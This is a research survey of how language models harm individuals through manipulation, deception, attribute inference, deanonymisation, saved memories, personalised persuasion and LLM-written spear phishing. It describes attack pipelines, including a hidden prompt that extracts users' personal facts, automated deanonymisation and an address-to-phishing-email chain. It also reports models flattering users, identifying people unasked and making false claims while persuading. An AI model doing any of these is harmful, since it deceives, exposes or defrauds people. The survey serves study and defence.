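# How language models can harm individual people through deception, manipulation and personalised content

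## What counts as harm to an individual, and how does manipulation differ from persuasion?

Criminals use language models to write to chosen victims, and companies can set up models to work against the customers who talk to them. A model can also flatter or mislead its user, or make false claims about a stranger, without being asked to. The resulting harms include lost money, bad medical or legal decisions, distress and damaged reputations. Many philosophers also consider it a harm to steer a person's decision by means that get around her judgement, even if nothing bad comes of it.

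A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes replies to the text it is given. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes the training as learning to predict patterns in how people use language, often from hundreds of billions of words. The text a model rates as likely is not always true. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hypothetical model whose training data contain the sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". The model may rate "Leila owns a cat" as quite likely, though that sentence was not in the data and may be false.

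Two further steps turn this raw predictor into a chatbot. One is training on human approval. People rate the model's replies, developers build a scoring rule that predicts those ratings, and they adjust the model until its replies score well. Approval is sometimes a poor measure of whether a reply helps, because raters can approve of wrong answers. The other step is adding a system prompt, which is the instructions a company gives the model before the conversation starts. Users usually don't see it. The company that offers the finished product is called the deployer, and it may not be the company that trained the model.

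### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, which the person is free to weigh. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason about the choice, for instance by exploiting a common bias or misrepresenting the facts. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, use "persuasion" more narrowly, for the rational kind alone.

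In a hypothetical case, a retired woman keeps her savings in a deposit account and asks her bank's chatbot whether to move them. The bank earns more if she moves them into its own investment fund.

The chatbot could reply with the fund's fees, its worst year, the likely effect of inflation on the deposit, and a question about how soon she may need the money. This is rational persuasion even if the facts worry her, since running short of money in old age is a reasonable thing to worry about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by the philosopher Robert Noggle in March 2026) makes the same allowance for graphic pictures of what smoking does, which add no new information but are not obviously manipulative. She does have to be able to understand the reasons, though. El-Sayed and colleagues consider an argument to be manipulation in disguise if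 it uses technical language that the listener cannot follow.

Now suppose the replies dwell on pensioners who ran out of money, repeat that the offer closes tonight whenever she hesitates, and add that most women her age have already switched. All of these statements could be true, but they still count as manipulation if they work by hurrying and frightening her into deciding without considering whether the fund suits her. Real conversations mix persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body, and they concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

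Deception means causing a person to hold a false belief. A bank's chatbot deceives a customer if it tells her that no scheme insures her deposit when one does. Most of these authors treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since guilt or flattery can move someone without creating a false belief. Manipulation doesn't require false statements either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. "Deception" can mean causing a false belief deliberately or causing one without intent, and the two senses are easily confused. A bank that writes the false insurance claim into the system prompt deceives its customer deliberately. A model may also produce the claim without such an instruction, because similar sentences were common in its training text or because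 raters liked confident answers. The customer then ends up with the same false belief, though possibly no one intended to deceive her.

Coercion removes a person's options without interfering with her reasoning. If the bank freezes her account until she buys into the fund, she understands what is happening, and complying may be her only sensible choice. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish both coercion and exploitation from persuasion. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances, such as charging her more because she cannot travel to a rival's branch.

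Nudging is hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation. A nudge changes how a choice is laid out so that people tend to choose one way, without forbidding anything or changing the costs much. The bank might list its fund first, tick the box in advance, or show the yearly fee in pounds instead of as a percentage. Susser and colleagues would ask whether each nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. On that test, showing the fee in pounds is harmless, like a nutrition label, but the ticked box is suspect because it works best on a customer who doesn't notice it. Defenders of nudges reply that something has to come first on any list. Noggle answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door on the way to the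 interview.

None of this is unique to computers, and a salesman or a leaflet could do most of it. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons why a chatbot changes the risk: it can adjust its approach to each reply, it can work over many conversations in steps too small to notice, and people review at most a small fraction of what it produces.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, the damage that follows from successful influence, from process harm, the wrong done by manipulating someone at all. Suppose a language model uses a countdown and frightening stories to get a woman to move her savings, and she loses a third of them in a bad year. Her loss is outcome harm, while the use of the countdown and the stories would be process harm even if she had lost nothing.

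Manipulation and a bad outcome can each occur without the other. Honest advice can turn out badly when both sides lack a fact that matters. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is convinced by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. Conversely, if the fund does well, the bank has still manipulated the woman, even though she is richer.

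Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms a person even when it leaves her better off, because it damages her autonomy, her capacity to make decisions that are meaningfully her own. It can lead her to pursue ends she has not chosen, or to act for reasons that are not really hers. For example, someone who secretly manipulates a man into eating well and exercising makes him healthier, but leaves him unable to understand why he lives as he does. Susser and colleagues don't conclude that manipulation is always wrong on balance, since saving a life might justify it. Noggle discusses a similar position, that manipulation always counts against an act but can be outweighed by something else. In his example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may do the right thing, but most people would still think it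 better to have found another way.

Not everyone accepts that manipulation undermines autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), Michael Klenk and Hancock's reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to demonstrate it by experiment. According to Noggle, the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulators typically rely on their targets making their own choices, and that manipulation is often benign or even valuable. She gives the example of courtship, which often involves a good deal of manipulation and may require it. Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that manipulation is never wrong as such, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right.

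These objections seem to weaken the theory more than the judgment about the bank. A customer who asks for advice about her savings is entitled to honesty, and one can think the countdown violates that entitlement without first defining autonomy. The objections do make it harder to call all manipulation "harm", because a manipulative message that doesn't change a person's beliefs, mood or bank balance may wrong her without leaving her worse off in any way that a study could detect.

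The clearest example is a failed attempt, in which the woman recognises the pressure, closes the window and leaves her money where it was. Susser and colleagues would say that the bank only tried to manipulate her, because manipulation succeeds only while its target is unaware of it. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that this makes the nature of the bank's act depend on how alert the customer was. The view also suggests that victims who could have noticed have failed in some way, and it encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Some of this disagreement is about vocabulary, since both sides can speak of "attempted manipulation". Claudia Mills, whom Noggle quotes, writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", to be pulled if they work. The moral point holds under either description, because the bank treated its customer that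 way whether or not it succeeded.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses propensity, meaning how often a model produces manipulative tactics, as a proxy for process harm. Its proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, meaning how far people's beliefs or actions change. A model can score high on one and low on the other. The law does not always make the same division. For example, the European Union's ban on manipulative AI applies only where significant harm results or is likely.

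### Does manipulation need intent?

The retired woman's case is easy to judge because her bank had a motive. It would be harder if nobody at the bank had asked for frightening stories, but the chatbot produced them anyway because such replies were associated with completed sales in its training.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional and hidden influence that targets weaknesses in a person's decision-making. On a strict reading, influence that nobody intended is not manipulation. This looks too strict even for human beings. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for manipulation to aim to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and it seems fair to call the presents manipulative, although Joan doesn't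 consciously intend to manipulate anyone.

Defining manipulation as hidden influence also has a problem, because people seem to be manipulated even when they recognise what is happening. Klenk borrows a case in which a father, frightened of New York, keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. She knows what he is doing, feels guilty anyway, and cancels the trip. Klenk adds a marketing expert who sees advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She understands the targeting but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Susser and colleagues anticipate such examples and suspect that they are usually failed attempts at concealment. That explanation fits the father only loosely and the expert hardly at all, since the advertisements affect her even though nothing is hidden from her.

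Dropping hiddenness has a price, because hiddenness was what separated manipulation from coercion. Klenk's replacement is carelessness. Someone manipulates another person, on this account, when two conditions hold:

- he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method;
- he disregards whether that method reveals to her whatever reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

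A manipulator may plan his method carefully without caring whether it helps his target see why she should agree. Coercion may then count as manipulation with force added, which Klenk accepts. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) renamed the idea "indifference", because "careless" had made readers think of lazy manipulators. It also explained how the idea could apply to machines, based on what function an influence serves and what explains the choice of means. A video site's recommender serves to keep people watching. Showing viewers a reason to watch plays no part in explaining its choices, so on this account it manipulates them, whatever its designers intended.

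This account covers the unprompted frightening stories, but it also implies that people can be manipulated with sound arguments, which many readers will resist. Klenk discusses a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments win elections, and he thinks she is still manipulating them. By the same reasoning, the retired woman could be manipulated by replies containing only accurate and relevant facts about the fund, if those facts were included only because they sell. El-Sayed and colleagues would call the same replies rational persuasion, because they define these terms by the output and its likely effect on her reasoning. Klenk says the risk of classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative is an open problem.

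Carroll and colleagues take an engineering approach. They describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems could use and suggest how to detect each one, but they don't settle on a single definition.

A system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so would raise its reward in training. In a causal diagram, there is an incentive to change the woman's beliefs if one arrow runs from the chatbot's message to her beliefs and another runs from her beliefs to the reward. The system might not act on this incentive. A model can also pick up manipulative phrasing without one, by imitating novels and web pages.

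Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, a definition that makes no claim about consciousness. One proposal they review, by Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Another looks at how behaviour adapts. In the bank example, a tester would change the situation so that urgency no longer produced sales, let the system adjust, and see whether the urgent messages stopped. If they did, the system was using urgency to produce sales, and if they persisted, habit or imitation is the better explanation. Several of these tests require knowing what the system predicts and what it is optimising, which is hard to extract from a language model's parameters.

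Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably essential to manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about the influence and assents to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows and does not assent is being coerced. The daughter in Klenk's example fits neither category, because she resents the pressure but nobody has stopped her from getting on the plane.

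Harm, the last feature, has to be judged against an alternative. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Without it, the retired woman might have spoken to a human adviser with a sales target, read a leaflet or done nothing, and whether she was harmed may depend on which of these is used as the comparison. Carroll and colleagues also reject treating all intentional influence as manipulation, since a tutoring program would then be manipulative for changing what its pupils believe about mathematics.

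Noggle lists the remaining options without choosing between them. One can drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that software ever manipulates, say that software manipulates in a looser sense, or attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care. Much of this need not be settled to judge the effect on the person. If a fright rushes her into a bad decision, she is harmed just as much whether or not anyone intended it. Intent matters much more for assigning blame and for predicting whether the behaviour will return in a new form after training has removed it.

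### Four routes to harm

Who, if anyone, intends the harm also gives a practical way of sorting cases.

1. **An outsider uses a model against a victim.** A fraudster has one write to the retired woman in the manner of her bank. The intent is his, and the model is a tool.
2. **A deployer uses a model against its own users.** The bank's system prompt tells the chatbot to push the fund and play down the fees. She chose to talk to it and has no view of the instruction.
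3. **Training produces the behaviour unasked.** She describes a poor plan for her savings, and the chatbot praises it, because raters tended to approve of replies that agreed with them.
4. **The model produces content about a third person.** A neighbour asks about her, and the reply states that a court once convicted her of fraud. She was never in the conversation and may not learn of it for months.

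The routes overlap. A company that offers a chatbot as a friend or partner, and trains it on how long people keep talking, may find that it becomes clingy. If the company never requested this behaviour but declines to remove it, the case falls somewhere between the second and third routes. *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics*, the peer-reviewed version of Jones and Bergen's survey, divides the field similarly. It lists criminal fraud, addictive companions and misaligned autonomous systems, along with political misinformation, which mostly concerns whole electorates.

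Earlier researchers sorted harms by kind of risk. Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, finished their taxonomy in the summer of 2021, before chatbots of this kind were widely used. It lists 21 risks in six areas, with no heading for flattery, and the harms to individuals fall under four of those areas. Personalised scams come under malicious uses. Exploiting a user's trust to extract private information or steer the user comes under human-computer interaction. False statements come under misinformation, and leaking or correctly guessing private facts about someone comes under information hazards.

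They also marked risks as "observed" or "anticipated". False information was already observed. Fraud and the exploitation of trust were only anticipated, including scams that would converse with the victim over several exchanges. One of their arguments about false information still holds: a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on it.

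*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that merges many such lists, used the scheme as its starting framework, partly because it was among the most cited. The scheme's most useful idea for individual cases may be that the origin of a harm points to the remedy. If a chatbot's reply reveals a woman's medical history, the source of the information makes little difference to her, but it affects what developers can do. If the model is repeating its training data, they can remove or redact the record. If it has correctly inferred her history from the way she writes, there is no record to delete, and the remedy has to restrict what the model may infer.

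## What can a model work out about a person, and does tailoring a message to them make it more persuasive?

Ordinary writing contains clues to who wrote it, and language models are good at picking them up. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forum user who complains about a commute and adds, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The comment doesn't mention a city, but a hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, named Melbourne.

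To measure how often such guesses succeed, Staab and colleagues took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They read the comments and labelled each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, relationship status, education, occupation and income where they could. Then they gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was nearly always right about sex (97.8%) and usually right about location (86.2%), even though it had no list of places to choose from. It was less accurate on age (78.3%) and income (62.5%), and the income figure is based on only 40 cases.

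These percentages measure agreement with careful human readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were correct. Staab and colleagues also picked forums where people tend to reveal personal details and dropped labels they were unsure of, so a typical writer may give away less. The bigger change is in cost and speed. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling, with the help of search engines. They estimated that the model cost 100 times less than a human reader and was 240 times faster.

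Deleting obvious personal details gives limited protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes details such as places, ages and organisations, and GPT-4 still identified the location correctly about 55% of the time. The tool worked best where the writer had stated the fact outright. In the hardest cases, where the clue was a turn of phrase or a local habit, it reduced GPT-4's accuracy by less than eight percentage points.

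Someone's personality is harder to check than the city they live in, and *Beyond Memorization* did not cover it. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which a model summarises the emotional tone of what someone says, looks for cues such as signs of responsibility or empathy, and scores the speaker from 1 to 5 on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The natural way to check these scores is against a questionnaire that the person fills in about herself, but her answers are less objective than an address.

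A chatbot can ask questions to draw out personal information instead of waiting for clues. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hidden instruction to find out where its user lived and the user's age and sex, while appearing to be a friendly conversation partner. Its guesses were right 59.2% of the time over 224 conversations. The users were also copies of GPT-4, playing 20 invented people and told not to reveal these facts, so real people might be more or less guarded. Anyone deploying a chatbot could put the same instruction in its system prompt.

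### From a profile to a name

Deanonymisation means linking anonymous or pseudonymous writing to a real person. Once someone has a profile of the writer's age, city and job, they must still match it to a person whose name is public. Investigators have long been able to do this by hand for a few important targets.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated both steps. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. One model removed the names, links and handles, and a second model with web search tried to identify each person. The second model named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

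People who link their accounts to their real names are not trying to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues say that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. They also tested interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who talked about their past research, the model identified nine, by the researchers' own judgement, and misidentified two.

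Models can link a person's writing much more often when the person has written more. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split each of 9,781 Reddit users' film discussions in half and asked models to match the halves. They set the confidence threshold so that nine in ten of the system's matches would be right. With that threshold, the system matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

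Two measures matter here. Recall is the share of findable people whom the system finds, and precision is the share of its answers that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how many of the people searched for are in the pool of candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues write it as

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

where π is the fraction of searches that have a true match, TPR is the recall, FMR is the rate of wrong answers when a match exists, and FPIR is the rate at which the system names somebody when no match exists. Suppose someone runs 10,000 accounts against a list of names, and only 100 of the account holders are on it. If the system finds 50 of them, gets 5 wrong, and names an innocent person for just 1% of the other 9,900, it produces 50 right answers and 104 wrong ones. A stalker or an angry employer acting on that output would more often than not pick the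 wrong person. A cautious system avoids this by abstaining more. Lermen and colleagues estimate that theirs could keep 90% precision when only one search in 10,000 had a match, but it would then find about 9% of the findable people.

Later work in 2026 with newer models found the same spread between easy and hard conditions. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews, each built on public facts about a real person who had taken questions on Reddit under their own identity. The five best of fifteen model set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48% of the interviews. Three models named the right person in 15 to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. In 1,250 real interviews from Anthropic's collection, however, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Everyone behind the artificial interviews had a web page describing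 them, which many ordinary people lack. The 3.4% is a minimum, because it leaves out correct guesses that the researchers could not confirm.

An attacker can use a model's stated confidence to filter out many wrong answers. In six of the set-ups in *AgentDoxx*, keeping only the answers that the model marked as highly confident raised the share of correct ones from 18–45% to 89–97%. Masking names, places and organisations gave limited protection. On a sample of transcripts that models had identified before masking, at least one model still succeeded 85.3% of the time.

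A model may also identify someone without being asked to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models harmless tasks involving anonymised records, and the models sometimes linked the records to individuals while doing them. An instruction to respect privacy reduced this kind of disclosure in Wen and Li's test, cutting the success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already retrieved it during its search.

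### What chatbots keep about their users

Someone who talks to a chatbot every day gives it far more information about herself than her forum posts would. With each message, the model also receives the earlier part of the conversation, the system prompt and, on many services, notes from past conversations. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) distinguishes the notes that users ask a chatbot to save from those that the provider's software derives from old chats. A model can also infer things about a user during a conversation, without either kind of note. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) gives the example of a woman who asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave. She hasn't described her health, her job or her relationship with her manager, but a model can make a plausible guess at all three.

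Two groups of researchers have examined the notes that chatbots save about users, with the users' consent. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, and found 2,050 saved memories. For 96% of these, the user's message contained no request to save anything. About 28% of the memories held personal data as European law defines it, and 52% recorded something psychological, such as a goal, a belief or a fear. One type of memory records that the user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions.

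OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details such as health information unless the user asked it to. But Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories ChatGPT had saved for 35% of the participants. This figure is approximate, because they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the entries, and it agreed with human readers only about three-quarters of the time.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied a much larger collection of 179,057 conversations from 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found personal health data in 21% of the conversations. They define health data broadly, including diet, sleep and exercise, but they rated 3.6% of the conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because a stigmatised condition appeared together with a precise location. Over 95% of the saved memories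 were again ones the user hadn't asked ChatGPT to keep. They add that these memories tend to record a passing symptom as a lasting trait, so a woman who once asked about forgetfulness might be recorded as having a memory problem.

Both groups looked at individually saved entries. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) announced a system that instead uses a background process to read across many conversations and keep a picture of the user up to date. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT plans a trip around a user's interest in wildlife photography, need for strong air conditioning and dislike of cramped seating when dining alone. Users can read a summary of what the system has gathered and correct it. People have good reason to want this kind of help, but a salesman could use the same details to persuade them to buy something.

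### Does the knowledge make a message more persuasive?

The retired woman described earlier, whose bank wants her savings in its own fund, might be more likely to agree if the bank's chatbot knew her age, politics and temperament. Researchers have tested versions of this idea with advertisements, debates and political conversations, and their results look contradictory.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported the most encouraging results for advertisers. In seven sub-studies with 1,788 people, the researchers asked early ChatGPT models to write messages for particular kinds of people, such as an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants filled in a personality questionnaire and judged the messages. Extraverts and people open to new experience tended to prefer the advertisements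 written for them. Matching on agreeableness made no detectable difference. Telling participants that a machine had written the advertisements to suit different personalities did not noticeably weaken the effect.

Matz and colleagues also asked about money. In one study of 192 people, participants who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more for the phone when they saw the extravert's advertisement. In another, with 196 people, the same step towards liberal politics went with an extra $2, out of a possible $100, for politicians who used liberal arguments. But each participant in these studies saw several messages and could compare them. When Matz and colleagues ran a preregistered version in which each of 320 people saw only one advertisement and one speech, the matched messages still got better ratings, while the effect on willingness to pay was close to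 zero and not statistically significant. (Preregistered means that the researchers had published their plan in advance.)

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found a similar benefit in ratings of persuasiveness. In its first two experiments, 440 and 804 people rated real political advertisements from Facebook. They found an advertisement more persuasive when the level of openness it appealed to was close to their own.

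Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested arguments rather than advertisements. They recruited 900 people for ten-minute online debates on subjects such as school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

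GPT-4 with the six facts was the most persuasive opponent. Participants who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side than those who debated a human without the facts (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This odds ratio means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater in 64.4% of comparisons that did not end in a tie. Human opponents were not detectably more persuasive when they had the same facts.

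The winning debater in that comparison was both a machine and better informed, so isolating the effect of personal data requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. The original paper reported a significant advantage there too, and this result was widely cited as evidence for personalised persuasion. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. By the same conversion, the informed GPT-4 might win from 49% to 69% of the comparisons. The experiment was too small to show whether the facts were useless or very useful.

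Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had no such problem with size. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far the conversation moved them compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. They tried personalisation in three ways:

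- They put the participant's initial opinion, and her written reasons for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included this material and nine more facts, such as age and party.
- They built a scoring model that used the same facts to choose, from a dozen or more possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that participant.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the methods added more than one point. The effect is probably real, but the average condition in these experiments moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of that.

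Estimating how many people change sides from a shift in points on an opinion scale requires an assumption. Suppose the opinions of a hundred people form a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' plainest instruction ("Be as persuasive as you can") achieved a shift of 8.34 points. If a conversation moved everyone by that much, about 13 of the hundred would cross from disagreeing to agreeing. Adding 0.43 points for personalisation would bring over fewer than one more.

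### Why the findings conflict

| Experiment | What the message used | What it competed with | What participants reported | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, preregistered study (320 people) | Extraversion or political leaning | A message for a different type of person | Rating of the message; what they would pay | Better ratings; no detectable effect on payment |
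| Salvi and colleagues, as corrected (900 people) | Six demographic facts | The same model without the facts | Agreement, 1 to 5 | 48.7% higher odds, but possibly none |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (76,977 people) | Prior opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine more facts | The same model without them | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 0.43 points |

Some of the conflict comes from what the studies compared tailored messages with. In all but the last of Matz and colleagues' studies, people saw either a message matched to them or one written for somebody else. An introvert who dislikes an advertisement full of parties may be reacting to the bad fit, and a good general advertisement might have suited her as well as a tailored one. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised models with models that already produced good arguments, so personalisation had less room to improve the result.

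Results also depend on which outcome a study measures, because people rate an advertisement as persuasive more readily than they change their minds, and do either more readily than they spend money. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave. The weak payment results in Matz and colleagues' preregistered study fit this pattern, even though the study asked only what people would hypothetically pay.

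A model given no information about a user in advance can still infer a good deal from what she writes during the conversation, as Staab and colleagues found, so its replies may still be tailored to her. The experiments by Salvi and Hackenburg therefore measured how much facts supplied in advance added to what the model could pick up during the conversation. Adapting to the person might have a larger effect than 0.43 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, although a conversation also has room for more arguments.

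The personal facts used in all three experiments, such as age group and party, were much less intimate than some of what people tell chatbots, for example that they have just been widowed or are afraid of outliving their savings. Ethics boards would not readily let researchers use such facts against a participant's financial interests. The small effect found in political debates is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a bank's chatbot with a long memory could be. Fraudsters can also use personal facts to make a message more believable, for example by naming the reader's bank, whether or not the arguments are tailored to the reader.

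### Models against human persuaders

A model may be more persuasive than a person even if personal data adds little, though the evidence for this is also mixed. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 without personal facts did slightly better than human opponents, but the difference could easily be chance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled such studies and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference, with results that varied widely by subject and by how interactive the exchange was. One paper it cites, by Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), found models more persuasive even than people with a financial incentive to persuade. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) also reports that models' appeals for donations outperformed those of human writers at every level of personalisation it tested.

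These averages may matter less to a potential victim than the price of persuasion. A bank or a fraudster cannot afford a skilled human persuader for every pensioner, but a model that is only as good as one could make persuasion on that scale affordable.

### What moves people more than personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight styles of argument, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, and found that offering many facts was the most effective. Models instructed to concentrate on information moved opinion by 10.60 points. By the pooled estimate, this was 2.29 points more than with the plain instruction, a gain about five times as large as the one from personalisation. Each additional checkable claim was associated with roughly 0.3 points more opinion change. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the change.

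Many of the models' claims were inaccurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. The errors don't seem to be what persuades people, because telling one model to make things up slightly increased its false claims but made it no more persuasive. Instead, they seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

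This makes rational persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation, because a single instruction to be informative produced many true claims and many false ones. The retired woman would have trouble telling them apart. The conversations in these experiments lasted nine minutes on average, which would give her little time to check 22 claims about an investment fund.

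## How well does phishing written for one person by a model work?

Phishing means sending fraudulent messages to get people to hand over passwords, card details or money, usually through a link. Most phishing messages are generic, such as a notice about an expiring password sent to thousands of people. In spear phishing, the criminal writes to one recipient and uses facts about that person, such as a job title or a current project, to make the sender believable.

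Language models can now do the research and writing that used to make spear phishing expensive. The largest test of how well they do it is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which Czybik, Kouam and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

### The university experiment

Czybik and colleagues worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, whose security office regularly sends its staff simulated phishing emails. The 7,741 recipients included researchers, administrators, technicians and student employees.

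The researchers started with only email addresses. Their software searched the web for each address and collected the first five results. A language model picked out the information about the address's owner, and a second model condensed it into a profile. A third model chose a plausible sender, such as a conference organiser, from a list of invented ones. A version of the same model with extra training then wrote an email containing a link. The search found information on 4,010 people, just over half of the staff.

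For comparison, the researchers sent two generic emails. One was a password notice for the university's file-sharing service, written by a person, and the other was an invitation to a staff survey, written by GPT-4o. They also had a senior security researcher write individual emails to 100 randomly chosen people, spending five minutes on research and two minutes on writing for each.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
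|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human writer | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, GPT-4o | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised, small open models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised, human writer | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails together had a click rate of 3.9%. The 10.0% rate is clicks divided by emails sent, while the other rates use emails delivered. On that basis it would be 10.4%. The human writer did much better than the models using the same sources, but with only 99 emails, the human writer's true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%.

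Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation by models "almost triples" the click rate. Their figure of 2.74 compares all the personalised emails, including the 100 by the human writer, with all the generic ones. Without those 100, the ratio is about 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, a news page from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, gives 2.4. This matches the ratio of the models' 10.0% click rate to the 4.1% for the human-written generic email.

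All of these ratios probably overstate the effect of personalisation. Only people with some public information could receive a personalised email, and these people also clicked more often than others on generic emails. Czybik and colleagues sent generic emails to a random sample of them as a control, and 32 of the 547 delivered emails (5.9%) drew a click. Compared with this group, personalisation by models raised the click rate about 1.8-fold, with a margin of error from roughly 1.25 to 2.5. This comparison still doesn't fully isolate the effect of personalisation, because the emails also differed in subject. An invitation to a conference may be more attractive than a request to change a password.

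### When more information did not help

Czybik and colleagues split the recipients of the models' emails into thirds by the length of their profiles, and the people with the most information online clicked least often. The click rates were 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle third and 6.3% for the longest.

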